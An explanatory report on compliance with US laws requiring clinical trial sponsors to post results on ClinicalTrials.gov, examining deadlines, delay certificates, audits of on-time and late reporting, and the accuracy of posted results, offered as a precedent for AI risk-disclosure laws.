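# Late and missing clinical trial results as a precedent for AI disclosure laws

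## What the trial reporting law requires

Since 2007, United States law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. The results of a large share of those trials have appeared late or not at all. This record provides some evidence about how often people meet legal deadlines for publishing safety information, and what happens when they miss them.

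California's SB 53 and a few other recent laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish documents about the models' risks. These laws are too new to have much of a compliance record, whereas the trial reporting law has nearly two decades of one. The trial law also applies to similar organisations, which hold the evidence on their own products and may lose something by publishing it. The comparison has limits, so the details of the trial duty matter. For example, a trial sponsor usually has a year to publish.

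### Registration, results and publication bias

In a clinical trial, researchers assign people to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, under a plan written in advance, and measure what happens to them. A trial registry is a public list of such trials. The sponsor registers a trial near its start by filing a description of its design, who may take part, the planned enrolment, the expected finish date, and the outcomes to be measured. The sponsor posts results separately, often years later, by filling in tables after the data have been collected.

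Registration alone is of some use because it shows which trials exist, and therefore which have not reported results. It also records the planned outcomes early, so readers can notice if a sponsor later switches to a more favorable one.

The results matter because of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of them will see an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, a doctor who reads every published trial of the drug will see only the positive result. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), by a group from Duke University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices), lists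 offsetting this bias as one purpose of the registry. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, criticized the same bias in April 2026 when he spoke of "overrepresenting successes and underrepresenting failures".

Before the 2007 law, both manufacturers and journal editors had been reluctant to publish data showing that a product was harmful or ineffective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication*. This skewed the literature and meant that other researchers could unknowingly repeat a failed study, exposing new volunteers to the same treatment.

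### How the duty came about

In 1997 Congress instructed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to build a data bank of trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, largely to help patients find a trial to join. The data bank, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000, according to the site's own chronology, *History, Policies, and Laws*, and at first held mostly NIH-funded studies. The 1997 provisions, which remain in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, allowed results into the data bank only with the sponsor's consent.

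The next requirements came from outside the federal government. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registering a trial a condition of publication, so teams that didn't register risked having no good journal to publish in. The same year, Maine passed a law requiring drug manufacturers to register trials of drugs sold in the state and submit the results. Maine repealed the law in 2011 to bring its disclosure laws into line with federal law.

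The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), a federal law enacted on 27 September 2007, extended registration to many more trials and made reporting results compulsory nationally for the first time. Section 801 of the Act required "basic results" for trials of approved products: the make-up of the patient groups, the number of patients who dropped out, a table of values for each primary and secondary outcome, and any agreement restricting what an investigator may say about the findings. The Act also set penalties, including fines of up to $10,000 a day. The results database opened in September 2008.

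Congress set deadlines for the government too. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH and the FDA, had 18 months to write a regulation on reporting harms. If it failed, a duty to post tables of adverse events, already written into the Act, would apply automatically after 24 months. HHS did not write the regulation in time, and the duty took effect in September 2009. HHS also had three years, until September 2010, to write a broader regulation expanding the results database, but Congress provided no fallback for this one. HHS published a proposal in 2014 and issued the regulation in September 2016, six years late.

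This regulation, the Final Rule, took effect on 18 January 2017, and sponsors had until 18 April to comply, according to the registry's page *Final Rule (42 CFR Part 11) Information*. Its largest change was to require results from covered trials of products that the FDA had not approved, if the trials were completed on or after 18 January 2017. The Act had left the department to decide whether to require those results. This change probably matters most for publication bias, since a drug that fails its trials seldom wins approval. The rule also required sponsors to upload the trial's protocol (its full written plan) and statistical analysis plan, so that outsiders could compare what a team reported with what it had planned to do. A parallel NIH policy for trials that the agency funds came into force the same year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov registered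 studies line graph*.

In the preamble to the rule, HHS took the view that sponsors did not have to report results for a trial completed before 18 January 2017 if the FDA had not yet approved the product when the trial ended, even if approval came later. So a company that won approval in 2015 based on a trial finished in 2013 did not have to report that trial's results. *Clinical Trial Results Will See Daylight* (2020), by lawyers at Mintz, estimates that this exemption covered about ten years' worth of trials.

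Charles Seife, a journalist at New York University, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, sued in December 2018. In *Seife v. HHS*, decided in February 2020, Judge Buchwald of the federal court in Manhattan agreed with them about the gap. Her decision depended largely on the word "is" in the Act, which requires results for each covered trial of a drug "that is approved". She read this to mean approved now, whatever the drug's status when the trial finished. Another clause supports her reading by making the results of trials completed before a drug's first approval due 30 days after that approval. HHS could not rely on the deference that courts then gave to agencies. *Federal District Court Holds Clinical Trial Sponsors Must Submit More Data* (Ropes & Gray, 2020) explains that the department had put its interpretation in a preamble and not in binding text, and that the judge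 found the statute unambiguous anyway.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to order the government to issue public notices against sponsors who had broken the law, but the court did not do so. Enforcement still depended on the FDA's discretion, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* (2020). The government did not appeal, and on 28 July 2020 the NIH accepted the ruling by changing the answers on a web page of frequently asked questions. *The Lost Decade* (2021), an article in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, called the decision at least symbolically important but warned that it would have less practical effect if the government took no steps to enforce it.

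The duty to report results still does not cover trials completed before 18 January 2017 on products that the FDA has never approved. This group probably includes trials of most of the drugs that failed in that decade.

### The duty, step by step

A trial covered by the law is called an "applicable clinical trial". *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), the text of the Final Rule, sets the tests for coverage for trials begun since 18 January 2017. The study must be interventional, meaning that investigators assign the treatment rather than only observe what doctors and patients choose. It must study a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates. It must also have a link to the United States, such as a site in the country, a US-made product exported for the trial, or an FDA file number for testing an experimental drug or device. Phase 1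 drug trials, which are small early tests of safety and dose, are exempt, as are small feasibility studies of devices. Under the rule, any trial with at least one arm (a group receiving a given treatment) and a pre-specified outcome counts as a "controlled" investigation, the Act's term, even if it has no placebo group.

The law places the same requirements on universities and hospitals as on drug companies, because it makes no distinction by type of sponsor or source of funding, according to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Much medical research still falls outside the law, including most trials of surgery, talking therapies or public health campaigns. In July 2024 the registry held more than 500,000 studies. Califf and colleagues reported a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to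 meet the criteria for coverage.

Each covered trial has exactly one "responsible party". By default this is the sponsor, meaning whoever holds the FDA file for the experimental product or, if there is no such file, whoever initiated the trial and has authority over it. The sponsor may give the role to the principal investigator, the scientist in overall charge, but only if that person runs the trial, controls the data, has the right to publish and can meet the reporting duties. If the investigator later stops qualifying, for instance by losing access to the data, the role returns to the sponsor.

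The responsible party must register the trial within 21 calendar days after the first participant enrols. Under the rule, a participant enrols by agreeing to take part after giving informed consent. The journal editors are stricter and want registration before anyone enrols. After registering, the responsible party must keep the entry current. The registry preserves earlier versions, so a sponsor can't change a planned outcome without leaving a record.

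Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is the day the last participant was examined or treated for the main outcome. The sponsor must still report a trial that stopped early if anyone had enrolled. The main results are due on time even if follow-up continues, and data on secondary outcomes collected later have their own one-year deadline. The sponsor must report how many people started and finished in each arm, their characteristics at the start, and the values and statistical tests for each outcome. It must also provide three tables of harms, covering serious adverse events, other adverse events that affected more than 5% of any arm, and deaths from any cause. Publishing a journal article does not satisfy the requirement. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science explains why in *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a page about an Oxford project that monitors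 the law: articles face editorial delays, often omit safety data, and can misreport the outcomes a team originally chose.

A sponsor can lawfully postpone results if it files before the deadline, and the main way to do so is with a delay certificate. For a product that the FDA had not approved for any use when the trial ended, the sponsor certifies that it is still developing the product and is seeking approval or may seek it later. A manufacturer testing a new use of an approved product can also certify, if it has applied for approval of that use or will apply within a year. In both cases, results are then due 30 days after approval, or 30 days after the company's application has been withdrawn for at least 210 days without being resubmitted. For a new use, an FDA letter ending the review without approval also starts the 30 days. In any case, the certificate expires two years after the sponsor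 files it.

The remaining routes depend on a decision by officials. The NIH can grant an extension for "good cause", more than once for the same trial. Neither the Act nor the rule defines the term, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) lists examples from the NIH, including a natural disaster at a trial site and the risk that early publication would bias data still being collected. HHS can also waive the duty altogether in extraordinary circumstances, but must explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days.

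The rule gives the NIH 30 days from submission to post the results. NIH staff review each entry by hand for errors, omissions and inconsistencies. If they send a list of problems, the responsible party has 25 calendar days to address them (15 for a registration). The review covers only the tables as submitted. The law does not require data on individual patients, so a reviewer can catch a column that doesn't add up but would have a hard time catching a plausible number that was wrong.

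### A worked example

For example, a company might run a phase 3 trial (a large, late-stage trial to support an application for approval) of a drug that the FDA has never approved. The first participant enrols on 10 May 2021, so the company must register the trial by 31 May 2021. The last participant has the final examination for the main outcome on 1 March 2024. If the company makes no further filing, results are due on 1 March 2025. If it submits them that day, the public should see them by the end of the month.

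Now suppose that the sponsor files a delay certificate on 1 February 2025. If the FDA approves the drug on 10 September 2025, results are due on 10 October 2025. If the FDA has made no decision and the company has not dropped its application, they are due on 1 February 2027, almost three years after the trial ended. Had the sponsor filed sooner, on 1 June 2024, the outer limit would have been 1 June 2026. Because the two years run from the filing, a sponsor that wants the longest delay does best to wait until just before the original deadline. (Summaries of the law often get this wrong: Califf and colleagues describe the delay as running up to two years from completion.)

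A trial that finished in March 2024 can therefore have no results posted in October 2026 without breaking any rule. An outsider may struggle to tell it from a trial whose results are a year and a half late. According to the Bennett Institute at Oxford, ClinicalTrials.gov does not publish which trials it has determined the law covers, or the exact type of extension a sponsor has obtained. The institute has to infer coverage from other fields in each entry, and it assumes that every certificate gives the sponsor the full two additional years.

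## How many trials report on time

Several research teams, and more recently the FDA, have estimated how often sponsors report results as the law requires. Their headline figures range from 13% to 78%. Sponsors have probably become more punctual since 2008, but much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some estimates include only results reported within a year, while others include late ones. They also use different tests for which trials the law covers. The number of covered trials is the denominator of every rate, so miscounting them can change the rate as much as sponsors' behavior does.

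### Three rates from the same trials

Suppose that 100 covered trials reach their primary completion date on the same day. Sponsors of ten trials file valid delay certificates shortly before the deadline, so 90 trials have results due at one year. Sponsors submit results for 36 of these on time and for more of them later. The table shows what an auditor with perfect information would find after 13 months and after 30 months.

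| | After 13 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 36 | 36 |
| Results submitted late | 4 | 27 |
| No results, valid delay certificate | 10 | 10 |
| No results, overdue | 50 | 27 |
| Reported on time (share of the 90 due) | 40% | 40% |
| Reported at all (share of the 90 due) | 44% | 70% |
| Overdue today (share of the 90 due) | 56% | 30% |

The on-time rate can't change once the deadline has passed, but the share reported at all keeps rising as late results come in. The same 54 trials missed the deadline in both columns, so the difference between 40% on time and 70% reported at all doesn't show that compliance improved.

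An auditor who couldn't see the delay certificates would count all 100 trials in the denominator. The on-time rate would drop to 36%, and after 30 months 37% of the trials would seem overdue, when the true figure is 30%.

The share of trials that report results on time can be much smaller than the share that report at all. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers trials of products that the FDA had already approved. By July 2018, 300 of these trials had ended, and 204 (68%) had results on the registry. Of those 204, 177 first reported 12 months or more after their primary completion date. The other 27, or 9% of the 300, reported sooner.

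The length of follow-up matters too. In *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period*, which covers 12,240 cancer trials, 10.6% had results one year after primary completion, 27.7% after two years and 51.1% after five. (These figures include journal articles, and the sample isn't limited to trials that the law covers, so none of them is a compliance rate.)

### The audits of 2012 and 2015

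Prayle, Hurley and Smyth published an early audit, *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, in 2012. They searched the registry on 19 January 2011 for trials completed in 2009, so every trial had had at least a year to report. They found 5,642 trials, then removed phase 1 and earlier trials, trials with no stated phase, trials without a US site, and trials of something other than a drug, biological product or device. This left 1,465 trials.

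At that time only trials of approved products had to report results, so the team looked up each drug in Drugs@FDA, the FDA's database of approved drugs. They judged that 738 trials had to report. Of these, 163 (22%) had results on the registry, compared with 10% of the 727 trials they judged did not have to.

The lookup involved some guesswork because approval depended on a drug's form. For example, the FDA had approved the antibiotic tobramycin as an injection but not as a dry powder for inhaling, so the duty to report covered trials of the injection but not of the powder. If an entry gave only a generic name, the team often couldn't tell which form patients had received, and they counted those trials as covered. When they kept only the 347 trials that named a brand for every drug, the share with results rose to 28%.

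Prayle and colleagues described the 22% as the share of trials that reported within one year, but they counted any results the registry showed on the day of their search. By then, a trial that finished in January 2009 had been over for two years, and one that finished in December 2009 for about 13 months. The 22% is therefore the share that had reported at all, after a short and uneven follow-up.

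The FDA said that the audit overstated noncompliance (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Disputes Study Findings, Goes After Some Clinical Trial Sponsors*). It objected that the count included trials that were not required to report, and that it treated results as missing when sponsors had submitted them but NIH staff had not finished checking them. In a letter to members of Congress, the NIH added that the audit should have left out uncontrolled trials. (The Final Rule later defined "controlled" so broadly that this exclusion would remove very few new trials.) The NIH also pointed out that a sponsor seeking approval for a new use could lawfully delay results for up to three years after completion by filing a certification that the public couldn't see.

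These are fair objections, and Prayle and colleagues had conceded most of them in the paper. They called their denominator "somewhat uncertain" and had no data on exemptions. But they also had a reasonable reply based on phase 4 trials, which by definition study drugs already on the market, normally for their approved use. The exemptions for unapproved products and new uses should rarely apply to these trials, yet only 31.3% of them had results. The rates that Gaffney reported from the dispute were also low. Industry sponsors reported within the required period 52% of the time, and the rates for trials that the NIH ran or funded were 21% and 14%.

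For *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues wrote an algorithm, with advice from the National Library of Medicine, to identify "highly likely applicable clinical trials" from registry entries. It selected 13,327 trials that had ended between 1 January 2008 and 31 August 2012. Sponsors had reported results within 12 months for 13.4% of them, and by 27 September 2013 for 38.3%.

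The 38.3% combines trials that had very different amounts of time to report, so it isn't a five-year rate, even though the study period was about five years long. A trial that ended in January 2008 had more than five and a half years to report, but one that ended in August 2012 had only 13 months. The share that eventually reported must be higher than 38.3%, but we can't tell from the published figure how much higher.

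Many of the 13,327 trials classed as "highly likely" to have a duty to report results probably had none. After reviewing a sample, the team estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials had no such duty, compared with 6% of those funded by the NIH and 9% of those funded by other public or academic bodies. Industry had funded about two thirds of the trials, so these estimates imply that roughly 32% of the whole set should be excluded from the on-time rate. On the most favorable reading, in which every on-time report came from the remaining 68%, about 20% of the trials with a duty to report met the deadline.

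Companies looked much better in the sample review than in the headline figure. Pacific Standard's *Labs Rarely Report Clinical-Trial Data on Time* reported that about one in five company-funded trials clearly had to post results and had not. Public and academic funders did worse. According to HealthDay's *Most Clinical Trial Results Not Reported on Time to Government*, only half of NIH-funded trials and 45% of academic ones had met the requirements or had a lawful reason for delay.

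### The first audit under the Final Rule

The Final Rule made it easier for outsiders to tell which trials the law covers, because its tests correspond to specific fields that sponsors must fill in on the registry. The first results under the new rules were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, audited the whole registry as it stood on 16 September 2019.

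Of the 316,342 trials examined, the law covered or probably covered 21,525. Most of these (16,650) had not yet reached their deadline, and another 666 were past the one-year mark but had delay certificates. The remaining 4,209 trials had results due, and half of them had 57 participants or fewer.

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%) and late for another 964, bringing the total reported to 63.8%. They had submitted no results for the remaining 1,523.

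The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the 365-day limit. The median includes trials that had not reported, because the team used the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts them as still waiting. So about half of all due trials had results by day 424. Since 41% had them by day 365, roughly another 9% must have arrived in the two months after the deadline. Many late sponsors were late by weeks, although a large group had still not reported.

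DeVito and colleagues dealt with most of the government's objections to the 2012 audit. They counted results as soon as a sponsor submitted them, even if NIH staff were still checking them. When an entry gave only the month of completion, they assumed the last day of that month. They left out trials whose registry data were too incomplete or contradictory to show whether results were due. These choices all favor the sponsors, so their count of 2,487 trials that missed the deadline is more likely to be too low than too high.

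A possible weakness is that 79% of the 4,209 trials were only "probably" covered. These trials began before the Final Rule took effect and ended after it, and their registry entries lack some of the data needed to apply the newer tests. If many of them in fact had no duty to report, they should have dragged the rates down. The team checked this at a reviewer's suggestion. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the definitely covered trials had lower odds of reporting at all, by about a third, and no clear difference in reporting on time. So wrongly included trials probably don't explain the poor result. (The definitely covered trials were an unusual group, though. To be due by September 2019, a trial that began after 18 January 2017 had to collect its main data within about 20 months.)

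The 666 trials with certificates matter more. Adding them to the count as compliant, which is arguably right for measuring whether sponsors obeyed the law, raises the rate from 41% to 49%. A measure of how often a doctor can find results a year after a trial should instead include them as missing, which lowers the rate to about 35%, assuming that none of them reported within the year. All three rates are below half.

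The audit also measured the on-time share each month from March 2018, and found that it stopped improving after July 2018. The increase from Anderson's 13.4% to 40.9% is harder to interpret. DeVito and colleagues note that both earlier teams had included trials with no duty to report, "understandably but incorrectly". Correcting Anderson's denominator gives about 20%, which is probably the better figure to compare with 40.9%. That still looks like a real improvement, although the two groups of trials differ in other ways. For example, the later group includes the trials of unapproved products that the Final Rule added.

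### How the TrialsTracker finds overdue trials

The same Oxford group turned its method into the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website that lists individual trials and their sponsors. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science describes the steps, which its software repeats each time it downloads the registry:

1. Check whether the law covers the trial. The software applies the Final Rule's tests to trials begun since 18 January 2017, and the looser "probable" criteria to those that began earlier and ended later. Each trial carries a tag to show which method applied.
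2. Find the primary completion date, or the overall completion date if the sponsor left the first one blank. An "anticipated" date counts too, once it has passed. The software ignores the trial's recruitment status unless it is "withdrawn", which means that nobody enrolled.
3. Add one year, or three years if the entry shows a delay certificate.
4. Wait another 30 days, to allow for the time the registry may take to post results. If the entry still shows no results, label the trial overdue.

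For example, if a trial finished on 1 March 2024 and has no certificate, the software would label it overdue from 31 March 2025. If the sponsor submits results and then cancels the submission before NIH staff finish checking it, the software puts the trial in a separate "overdue (cancelled results)" category until the sponsor resubmits.

The third step can hide some breaches, because FDA approval can end a certificate before the two years are up. In the earlier worked example, approval made the results due on 10 October 2025, but the TrialsTracker would not list the trial as overdue until after 1 March 2027. The sponsor could break the law for more than 16 months without appearing on the list.

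The registry keeps some information confidential for commercial reasons, including whether a trial is part of a company's application for drug approval. When that fact alone would determine whether the law covers a trial, DeVito and colleagues exclude the trial from their count to avoid wrongly accusing anyone. Outsiders don't know how many of these trials there are or what their reporting rate is.

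Counts of overdue trials can also be too high. A sponsor whose trial is running slowly may forget to move the anticipated completion date, and a year after that date the trial will look overdue even though data collection hasn't finished. DeVito and colleagues reply that the law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so a sponsor who only appears to be late has still broken the law. They are right about the law, but a count of overdue trials treats failing to update a date the same as withholding results, which is a much more serious breach.

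The registry also doesn't record why a result is missing. An overdue entry looks the same whether a company is hiding a failed drug or an investigator has changed jobs and forgotten to report. Audits of this kind can therefore measure how often trials fail to report on time, but they provide very little evidence about motive.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent full count from the TrialsTracker. In April 2025 the site showed results for 20,039 of 25,691 trials (78%) and none for the other 5,650 or so.

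The 78% is almost certainly the share of trials that have ever reported results, although Malički and colleagues describe it as the share that reported within one year of primary completion. DeVito and colleagues, who built the tracker, count a trial as "reported" if its sponsor has submitted results, however late. The site's front page, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, has separate labels for "reported" and "reported (late)" in its list of trials, but its headline figure is the percentage reported. The 78% should therefore be compared with the 63.8% from 2019, not the 40.9%.

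In April 2026, the FDA reported in *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* that an internal analysis had found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to be required to report them. The FDA's description of these trials matches the law's criteria for coverage, but the FDA did not give the number of trials, the years they covered or the method.

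The FDA's figure is oddly worse than the tracker's from a year earlier. The agency can see confidential data, so it may have included trials that the Oxford group has to leave out. It may also have counted some trials that were not overdue. Citeline, a company that sells data and services to drug developers, noticed this problem in the reminders that the FDA sent to sponsors of more than 3,000 trials in March 2026. The FDA's criteria seemed to include trials with valid delay certificates and trials whose results NIH staff were still checking. If the internal analysis used similar criteria, the true share of overdue trials is below 29.6%, but nobody outside the agency can tell how far below without knowing the method.

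The 13.4% and 40.9% figures are on-time rates, but the 70.4% figure includes late results, so the three can't be read as a trend over time. The rates that include late results are 38.3% in 2013, 63.8% in 2019, 78% in April 2025 and 70.4% in the FDA's analysis.

Even this second series doesn't reliably show whether sponsors have become more punctual. In September 2019 no trial in the Oxford count was more than about 20 months past its deadline, but by April 2025 sponsors of the oldest trials had had more than seven years to report late. As in the invented cohort, the share of trials reported, whether on time or late, would have risen even if sponsors had missed their deadlines just as often. Neither the FDA's figure nor the tracker's headline figure shows what share of trials now report on time.

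### Recent studies of narrower groups

In *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues used Anderson's algorithm to select 255 trials in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, from May 2024 registry data. Only 33 (13%) had reported results within 12 months, but 211 (82.7%) had done so within five years.

Kendall and colleagues excluded every trial that had no results, so their 13% is not comparable to Anderson's 13.4%, although they call the two sets of rates "remarkably similar". The 211 trials that reported within five years and the 44 that took longer make up the full sample of 255. The study therefore measures how long sponsors took when they did report (the median was a little over two years), but not what share of sponsors reported. Including the missing trials would lower both of the study's percentages.

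The same choice affects a comparison over time. Kendall and colleagues found that 73.6% of the pre-2017 trials had reported within five years, against 95.3% of the later ones, and they credit the Final Rule with an improvement. However, a trial that finished in 2021 could only enter the sample if it had reported by May 2024, about three years later. The more recent trials therefore had to report within five years to be in the sample, which explains at least part of the improvement.

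Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. On average, results took more than a year to post. This doesn't show that most sponsors were late, since a few very long delays can pull an average above a year. More fundamentally, many of the studies ended before the drugs were approved, so with a delay certificate, a wait of two years or more might have been legal.

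The California study is more useful on punctuality, although only a small part of it concerns the law. Malički and colleagues collected 1,091 trials linked to seven universities in the state, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Sponsors had posted results on the registry for 46% of them. When the team also counted journal articles, conference abstracts and posters, 84% had results. Neither number is a compliance rate, because the sample includes many trials that the law doesn't cover, such as studies of behavioral treatments.

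According to the TrialsTracker, results legally had to be reported for 92 of the 1,091 trials. Sponsors had reported 65 of these late, and nine were still overdue in January 2025, so at most 18 (20%) were on time. This is about half the rate DeVito and colleagues found for all sponsors, but the group is small, and a California university was the responsible party for only two of the nine overdue trials.

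Malički and colleagues treat the 92 as all the trials in their sample that were legally required to report results, but this is probably an undercount. The TrialsTracker covers only trials whose results were due from January 2018 onward. The 2007 Act already required basic results from, for example, a 2015 trial of an approved drug, but that trial would not appear in the tracker.

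## Whether posted results are complete and accurate

The audits count a trial as reported once its sponsor has submitted results, even if the entry is incomplete or wrong. An entry can arrive on time and still leave out an outcome, a death, or the statistical test needed to interpret the numbers. Outsiders rarely have the patient data, so they compare the entry with another document, such as the journal article or the FDA's review of the drug. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but often doesn't show which.

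### What the form and the reviewers check

Sponsors enter results in an online form that marks the required fields, offers drop-down menus for fields with a fixed set of answers, and displays automatic error messages, according to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Sponsors must clear every error before they can submit an entry for review.

A reviewer at the National Library of Medicine then checks the entry against the library's *ClinicalTrials.gov Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018). For example, the number of people who started the trial must match the enrolment figure unless the sponsor gives a valid explanation. The entry must contain all the data collected for every planned primary and secondary outcome, or explain why they are unavailable. It must also list every serious adverse event, including those not attributed to the treatment. Sponsors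 can't substitute a written conclusion for the numbers. The reviewer sorts problems into "major issues", which the sponsor must correct or address, and "advisory issues", which are suggestions.

Reviewers are good at catching entries that make no sense. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a mean of 263 hours of sleep per day. The trade publication *In Vivo* described a 2018 submission that listed 121%, 133% and 111% of participants as having responded to treatment.

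But Zarin and colleagues point out that reviewers can't tell whether a plausible figure, such as a mean age of 62.4 years, is true. The 2018 criteria state that the review "cannot ensure that the information is 'truthful and non-misleading'", and that a posted entry doesn't necessarily comply with the law. Whoever submits an entry is therefore responsible for its truth. Section 11.6 of the Final Rule, as published in the eCFR, forbids false or misleading information and makes it punishable by fines or other civil or criminal remedies.

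### How often first submissions fail

Most first submissions fail the review. In *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, Dobbins, Cox and colleagues studied 358 first submissions from four weeks in July and August 2015 and found major issues in 240 (67%). The researchers all worked for the registry.

The failure rate was higher between May 2017 and September 2018, at about 77%. Only 31% of industry submissions and 17% of other submissions passed the first time. The Final Rule had added new requirements by then, which may explain some of the increase.

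Dobbins and colleagues looked more closely at 215 of the 2015 submissions. The most common problem, in 40% of them, was an invalid or inconsistent unit of measure. About a quarter didn't explain a scale well enough, for instance by leaving unclear whether a higher score was better or worse for the patient. Another 22% contained written results or conclusions. Industry submissions had an average of 1.9 kinds of major issue, compared with 2.5 for the rest. (The 215 were a convenience sample, so these percentages may not hold for all submissions.)

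Such faults look more like carelessness or trouble with the form than attempts to hide a bad result. They still matter because a reader can't use a number without knowing its unit. The review probably makes many entries understandable that otherwise wouldn't be, but each round of corrections takes time.

Since January 2020 the library has been able to post results within 30 days even if the review isn't finished. These entries carry a prominent note and the reviewer's brief comments, according to *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (Elliott, Fine and colleagues, 2020). Readers may now find entries with known faults, but the comments help them see where the faults might be.

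### Missing statistical tests

In *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016) checked whether sponsors had posted the statistical tests that the law requires. From the 17,536 studies with posted results in June 2015, they selected 2,823 completed phase 3 or 4 trials that had randomly assigned participants to one of two arms. All were superiority trials, which aim to show a difference between treatments.

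For the first primary outcome, only 1,400 of these trials (50%) reported an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the treatments worked equally well. The other 1,423 reported only separate results for each arm. The share was only slightly higher, at 53%, among the 1,794 trials that the library's algorithm flagged as likely to be covered by the Act, so the inclusion of trials with no legal duty to post results explains little of the shortfall.

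Results for each arm can easily mislead a reader who doesn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Suppose that 60 of 150 patients recover on a new drug and 45 of 150 recover on a placebo. The recovery rate is a third higher on the drug, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance is still a plausible explanation.

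Dechartres and colleagues were able to do this kind of calculation for 929 of the 1,423 trials. They found a significant result in 37% of them, compared with 60% of the trials that had posted an effect or p-value. They took this as a sign that sponsors may be more likely to post the test when it favors them.

That's plausible, but the trials without a posted test were also smaller (a median of 156 participants, compared with 270 in the others) and more often compared one active treatment with another. Both features make a significant difference harder to find, and the comparison of 60% with 37% doesn't adjust for them. Sponsors may also have planned more sensitive analyses than the simple ones outsiders can run on summary data. So we don't know how much of the gap comes from selective posting.

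Whatever the cause, a reader who relied on the posted tests would overestimate the share of trials with significant results. Adding the 929 calculated results lowers that share from 60% to 51%. The team could not calculate a p-value for the remaining 494 trials. In 187 of these the sponsor had posted only percentages, and in 95 it had not given a mean and standard deviation.

The review process seems to allow these omissions. Under the 2018 criteria, reviewers look for a missing p-value only if the sponsor has named a test that normally produces one. The criteria don't clearly stop a sponsor from leaving the whole statistical section blank. They do call for participant counts where appropriate and a measure of spread alongside each average, so outsiders should at least be able to do the calculation more often.

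Posted results remain incomplete in at least one specialty. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, published in December 2025, compares the registry entries for 258 trials with their journal articles. For 69.4% of the trials, the registry lacked the p-value, the statistical method or both.

### Registry entries against journal articles

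*Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications* (Hartung, Zarin and colleagues, 2014) compared the registry entries for 110 trials with the matching articles. The trials came from a 10% random sample of phase 3 and 4 trials that had posted results, had at least two groups, and had finished before 2009. The value of the primary outcome differed between the two sources in 22 trials (20%), and its description differed in 16 (15%). The number of secondary outcomes differed in 80% of the trials.

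The number of people with a serious adverse event differed between the registry and the article in 38 trials, and the registry had the higher number in 33 of these. Of the 84 trials with serious adverse events on the registry, 11 had articles that didn't mention such events and five had articles that reported that there were none. Of the 29 trials with deaths on the registry, 28% had a different count in the article.

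Hartung and colleagues caution that it's unclear which source is more accurate. Their sample also came from the earliest entries, made when sponsors were still new to the form.

Later comparisons also found many mismatches. *Study Finds Widespread Problems in Reporting of Clinical Trial Results* (Gaffney, 2014) described a comparison of 96 trials published in prestigious journals in 2010 and 2011, of which 93 had at least one discrepancy. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one in 74% of phase 3 trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. The lower figure may not mean that reporting improved, because the share of trials with "at least one" discrepancy depends heavily on how many items the researchers compare. It also counts a trivial mismatch the same as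 a missing death. Hartung's figure of 20% for mismatches in the value of the primary outcome is more informative.

There is more evidence that articles leave out harms. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* starts from a random sample of 300 trials with serious adverse events on the registry. Of the 202 with a matching article, 30 (15%) had articles that either didn't mention serious adverse events or reported none. The other 98 had no matching article, so a doctor who read only journals would have missed their results. This sample could not reveal articles that list events the registry omits, because every trial in it had events on the registry. Hartung's result is better evidence on this point, since that comparison could find omissions in either source.

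*ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (2016) checked the registry's posted results for 100 trials of newly approved drugs against the FDA's medical and statistical reviews. Of 137 primary outcomes on the registry, 130 (95%) had matching definitions and 107 (78%) had matching results. Most of the differences were smaller than 10%, and some results counted as not matching because they had no counterpart in the FDA's documents.

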